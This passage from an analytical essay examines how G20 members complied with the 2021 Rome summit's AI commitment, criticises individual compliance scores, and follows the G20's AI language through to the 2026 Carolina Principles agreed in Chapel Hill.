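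The climate negotiations show how reaching agreement can weaken a commitment. Kirton reports that an early draft put net zero emissions "by 2050", while the final text has "by or around mid-century". The pledge to end coal financing kept its original date, but the G7 countries had already made a similar promise in June, and China's president had announced an end to such financing in September. The large powers had made no comparable decision on AI for the declaration to record. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that he had been told the G7 negotiated the declaration before other members saw it, which is unlikely to have made those members more willing to accept new duties.

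This defence is incomplete, because in Kirton's account of the final weeks the fights were over climate and finance, and AI does not come up. The sherpas were also trying to cut the draft to 20 pages or fewer. Paragraph 47 may be short because they needed space, or because few leaders cared enough about AI to ask for more.

Critics can answer that the wording left nothing to enforce, whatever the reason for it. A government that opens an AI research centre and one that gives citizens a right to challenge automated decisions can both claim to have advanced the Principles. Without a baseline, nobody can show that either has done too little. In 2023 CAIDP was still asking G20 leaders to implement the AI guidelines they had adopted in 2019.

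Both arguments have merit, but the need for consensus is a better reason for omitting a target than for omitting a report. In paragraph 33, the leaders asked the OECD and the International Labour Organization to keep reporting every year on women's employment, a subject on which G20 societies also differ widely. The OECD had surveyed members' AI policies only a year earlier. Asking it to repeat the survey would not have forced any government to change its laws, and the results could have been used to measure progress on the promise in paragraph 47.

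## What members did with the commitment after Rome

The leaders asked no one to report on paragraph 47, so the only systematic check came from outside. The G20 Research Group in Toronto and the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA) in Moscow have graded G20 members on their summit promises since 2009. For Rome they picked 21 of the 225 commitments, including the one on AI, and looked for action by members between 1 November 2021 and 14 October 2022.

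All the analysts who signed entries in the AI chapter belonged to RANEPA's team, so Russian state employees graded Russia as well as the other members. They gave Russia a middling score of 0, which doesn't suggest favouritism.

### The test for each score

The G20 Research Group and RANEPA scored each member −1, 0 or +1 on AI against the five 2019 recommendations to governments, which cover research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation. A member scored +1 if it took strong action on all five and some of that action served MSMEs or start-ups. A member that fell short of this but took strong action on at least one scored 0, and a member that took none scored −1. Strong action meant concrete steps backed by money, legal changes or new institutions, rather than just declaring intentions or attending talks.

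These recommendations are the half of the 2019 text that the G20 had only "taken note of". The researchers did not grade members on the five principles, so a government could earn +1 without making any AI system easier to explain or helping anyone challenge an automated decision. This choice is defensible because the principles mostly address companies and the recommendations address governments. But it means the score measures AI policy in general and is a poor guide to whether AI became more trustworthy.

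The researchers also graded members against a shortened version of the leaders' sentence. Their quotation ends with a full stop after "competition and innovation" and omits the leaders' mention of diversity, inclusion and international cooperation. The fifth recommendation still covers cooperation, but the researchers did not check diversity and inclusion.

### Ten members at +1

Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union scored +1. Australia, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey scored 0, and South Africa scored −1. The average across the 20 members was +0.45.

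The researchers convert a score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1), so +0.45 becomes 72.5%, rounded to 73%. The 73% is not the share of members that complied, since only half did so fully, and a G20 in which every member scored 0 would still get 50%.

The earlier *2021 G20 Rome Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) covered the period up to 22 June 2022.

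| | Interim, to 22 June 2022 | Final, to 14 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at +1 on AI | 8 | 10 |
| Members at 0 on AI | 10 | 9 |
| Members at −1 on AI | 2 | 1 |
| Average for AI | +0.30 (65%) | +0.45 (73%) |
| Average for all 21 commitments | +0.37 (68%) | +0.45 (73%) |

AI thus started slightly behind the other commitments and ended level with them, in joint 13th place. The ranking partly reflects how little each promise required. Promises to support inclusive growth and an inclusive recovery came top with +0.90, but a government can hardly fail to "support" a recovery. The promise to stop financing coal plants abroad by the end of 2021, one of the most precise in the declaration, came joint last with −0.35. The AI promise also required little, but the researchers turned it into a fairly demanding checklist, which may be why it landed in the lower half.

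### Do the scores fit the evidence?

China's +1 is based on two listed actions: a foreign ministry position paper on military uses of AI, and an official's announcement that the industry ministry would help small firms move into fields such as AI and the metaverse. Both look like the declarations of intent that the test excludes, and it's hard to see how they could cover five areas. The entry omits China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022.

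Australia's entry also lists two items, a public consultation on regulating automated decisions and a court ruling that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law. The analyst concluded from these that Australia had taken "strong actions in all areas" and withheld a score of +1 only because none of the actions targeted small firms.

Canada's much longer list includes a provincial AI fund, CAD 80 million for teaching children digital skills and a bill to regulate AI, yet the analyst credited Canada with strong action in just one area. The analyst also wrote that nothing targeted small firms, despite citing in the first item a government notice that invited small businesses to develop an AI decryption service.

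Germany received a score of 0 based on a single programme, which brought African and Asian policymakers together in Cape Town. Germany ranked third across all 21 commitments, so it seems more likely that the researchers missed some of its actions than that the government did little. In April 2022, France and Germany announced €17.9 million for five joint AI projects, some involving small and medium-sized firms, but the chapter lists the money only under France.

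That fund helped raise France's score from 0 to +1 between the two assessments. The second assessment also added a compromise text of the EU's AI Act, which France had circulated on 15 June. Both came before the interim cut-off, so the score rose because the researchers had found more evidence rather than because France had taken new action over the summer.

The rise in Brazil's score had more to do with new events. Dawe and colleagues had credited the country with strong action in three areas. In September 2022, its ministries signed a deal for free Oracle training materials, held an innovation event in Goiânia and relaunched a start-up programme. Saudi Arabia moved from −1 to 0 partly because of a prize launched on 26 October, twelve days after the period ended.

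South Africa's −1 records that the analyst searched five government websites and found nothing. That is weak evidence that nothing happened.

With 20 members, changing one member's score by one point moves the average by 0.05. If China and France had received 0, the average would have been +0.35, or 68%. The average is too sensitive to individual scores to support fine comparisons with other commitments, but the broad finding that most members had some AI policy under way is surely right.

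### After Rome, or because of Rome

The more convincing entries describe measures that resemble what the leaders promised. In April 2022 Japan's economy ministry published a guidebook on the practical steps small and medium-sized firms can take to start using AI, which is the sort of help the valve maker needed. Brazil offered BRL 80 million in grants for AI projects in start-ups. Italy adopted a programme of 24 AI policies, including support for start-ups and for certifying AI products, and set aside €45 million for research and innovation in AI and two other technologies.

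None of this shows that the Rome summit caused members to act. Italy presented its programme 24 days after the summit, so its officials had almost certainly begun writing it beforehand. Italy also held the G20 presidency at the time, and Italian policy may well have influenced the G20 text rather than the reverse. Japan had hosted the meeting that adopted the Principles in 2019, and its January 2022 governance guidelines put its own national AI principles into practice. France worked on the AI Act because it held the presidency of the EU Council, and the European Commission had proposed that law before the Rome summit.

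Under the researchers' rule, only action after the summit counts, but some of the items listed predate the commitment. The entry for Japan includes a workshop from July 2021, and Turkey's includes a national strategy from that August.

In the entries for the 20 members, no government cites the Rome declaration as its reason for acting. The researchers did not compare members with similar countries outside the G20 or with their own actions the year before, either of which would have been a better test of influence. A declaration can have an effect without being cited, for instance by helping a ministry win an argument over its budget. The lack of citations therefore doesn't prove that Rome had no effect, but it does mean that the 73% is not evidence that it had one.

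The G20 Research Group acknowledges that its scores rely on public information and may change in response to corrections, which it invites. A −1 does not necessarily mean a member was unwilling to act, since some policies take more than a year. A +1 may only require clear progress if the promise runs for several years. The group also suggests counting an intention to act as a sign of compliance when a commitment is new. That leniency might explain China's score, but it contradicts the AI chapter's definition of strong action.

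Whether intentions count matters because some of the listed proposals later failed. The entry for Canada lists a bill to regulate AI, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The entry for the EU lists a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, which the Commission withdrew the same year.

### From Bali to Johannesburg

The leaders did not follow up on the commitment at their next summit, in Bali in November 2022. Their passages on digital transformation covered connectivity, data flows and online safety but did not mention AI.

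The leaders returned to AI in New Delhi in September 2023, a little over nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and gave it its own paragraph. They reaffirmed their commitment to the G20 AI Principles and listed issues that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, bias and human oversight. Rome's paragraph 47 had mentioned none of these. They also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would take account of risks. The New Delhi paragraph covered risks more fully than Rome's but dropped the focus on small firms. Its commitment to the principles was also weaker, because reaffirming a commitment requires less of a government than advancing its implementation.

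At the Rio summit in November 2024, the leaders kept much of this language and paid more attention to AI in the workplace and the role of the United Nations. The Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 discussed AI in the context of development, especially in Africa. The United States boycotted that summit, and Argentina, whose president did not attend, said publicly that it could not endorse the text. The United States took over the G20 presidency a few days later.

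### The Carolina Principles

The innovation ministers of the G20 (2026) met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Their statement mentions the 2019 text once: "We acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles." A companion text on jobs and skills, the AI Prosperity Objectives of the G20 (2026), also "acknowledge[s]" them. The ministers withdrew none of the leaders' earlier promises, but "acknowledge" is a weak verb. Over seven years, the G20's wording had strengthened from "welcome" to "advance the implementation" and then weakened to something close to "takes note of".

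The ministers put their weight behind a new set of three principles, which cover emerging technologies in general:

1. Advance discovery, by paying for basic research, attracting private investment and removing whatever delays research and development.
2. Speed up commercialisation, by promoting secure testing in real conditions and smoothing the path from development to market.
3. Enable adoption, by applying existing rules for each sector where appropriate and keeping new regulation for problems that those rules cannot address.

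Under the third principle, a government would first check whether existing medical device rules cover an AI system that reads X-rays. It would write a new rule only for what those rules don't cover, such as software that keeps changing after approval.

The 2019 recommendations also include research funding, controlled testing and adapting existing rules, and the Trieste ministers had suggested regulatory sandboxes. Unlike the five older principles, however, the new ones contain no demands on AI actors about fairness, explanation or accountability. The separate text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), opens with a call for all levels of government to "intentionally promote innovation". In 2021, by contrast, the G20 had paired encouraging innovation with implementing principles of trustworthy AI.

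Small firms were the focus in 2021, but the Chapel Hill statement mentions MSMEs only once, in a sentence about technical standards and international trade, and does not mention start-ups. Its practical plans concern AI in public services, where the ministers aim to run pilots and develop ways to measure their results. This goes further on measurement than the G20 did in 2021, though governments would measure the value of the pilots, not progress on the AI Principles.

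The Chapel Hill ministers offer workers more than the Trieste Policy Examples, which contained nothing for people whom AI might replace. They want to support retraining and prepare people for "AI-driven transitions". But the means are loose, and the sentence on how governments will pursue these aims uses the word "voluntary" three times. The G20 statement also refers to privacy, fundamental freedoms and protecting people from risks, so it is not only about growth.

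### Who agreed to what in Chapel Hill

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He said all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The article described the outcome as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) also reported a consensus that overcame political differences. The statement was issued on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so it does not establish whether every member sent one.

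Before the talks, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The Star reports that the Carolina Principles do call on countries to avoid creating such bodies. The summary of the principles in the ministers' statement omits that call and qualifies the preference for existing rules with "where appropriate".

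Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, argued that governments need not start from scratch each time a new technology appears. *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026) reported that he also reassured members that adopting the principles would not mean harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulators. This presumably made the principles easier to accept, but it also meant that members would be agreeing to less.

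The European Commission could accept the text on those terms. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, played down the gap between the EU and the US and argued that American courts end up doing some of the policing, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). She also saw state laws leading to the same protections, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). In her view, the two sides disagree more about how to reach the safeguards than about whether to have them. This position is convenient for the Commission, which can endorse the principles and keep the AI Act by arguing that AI raises problems older rules cannot address.

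Other members were less enthusiastic. Canada's delegation went to Chapel Hill to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", Geo News reported. China had reportedly endorsed the principles, but nine days after the meeting a commentary on a Chinese state-run news site, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (申, 2026), accused the United States in its headline of hiding a self-interested calculation in them.

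The leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. If they borrow from the Chapel Hill statement as they did from the Trieste declaration in 2021, they will put the Carolina Principles first and only acknowledge the older ones.
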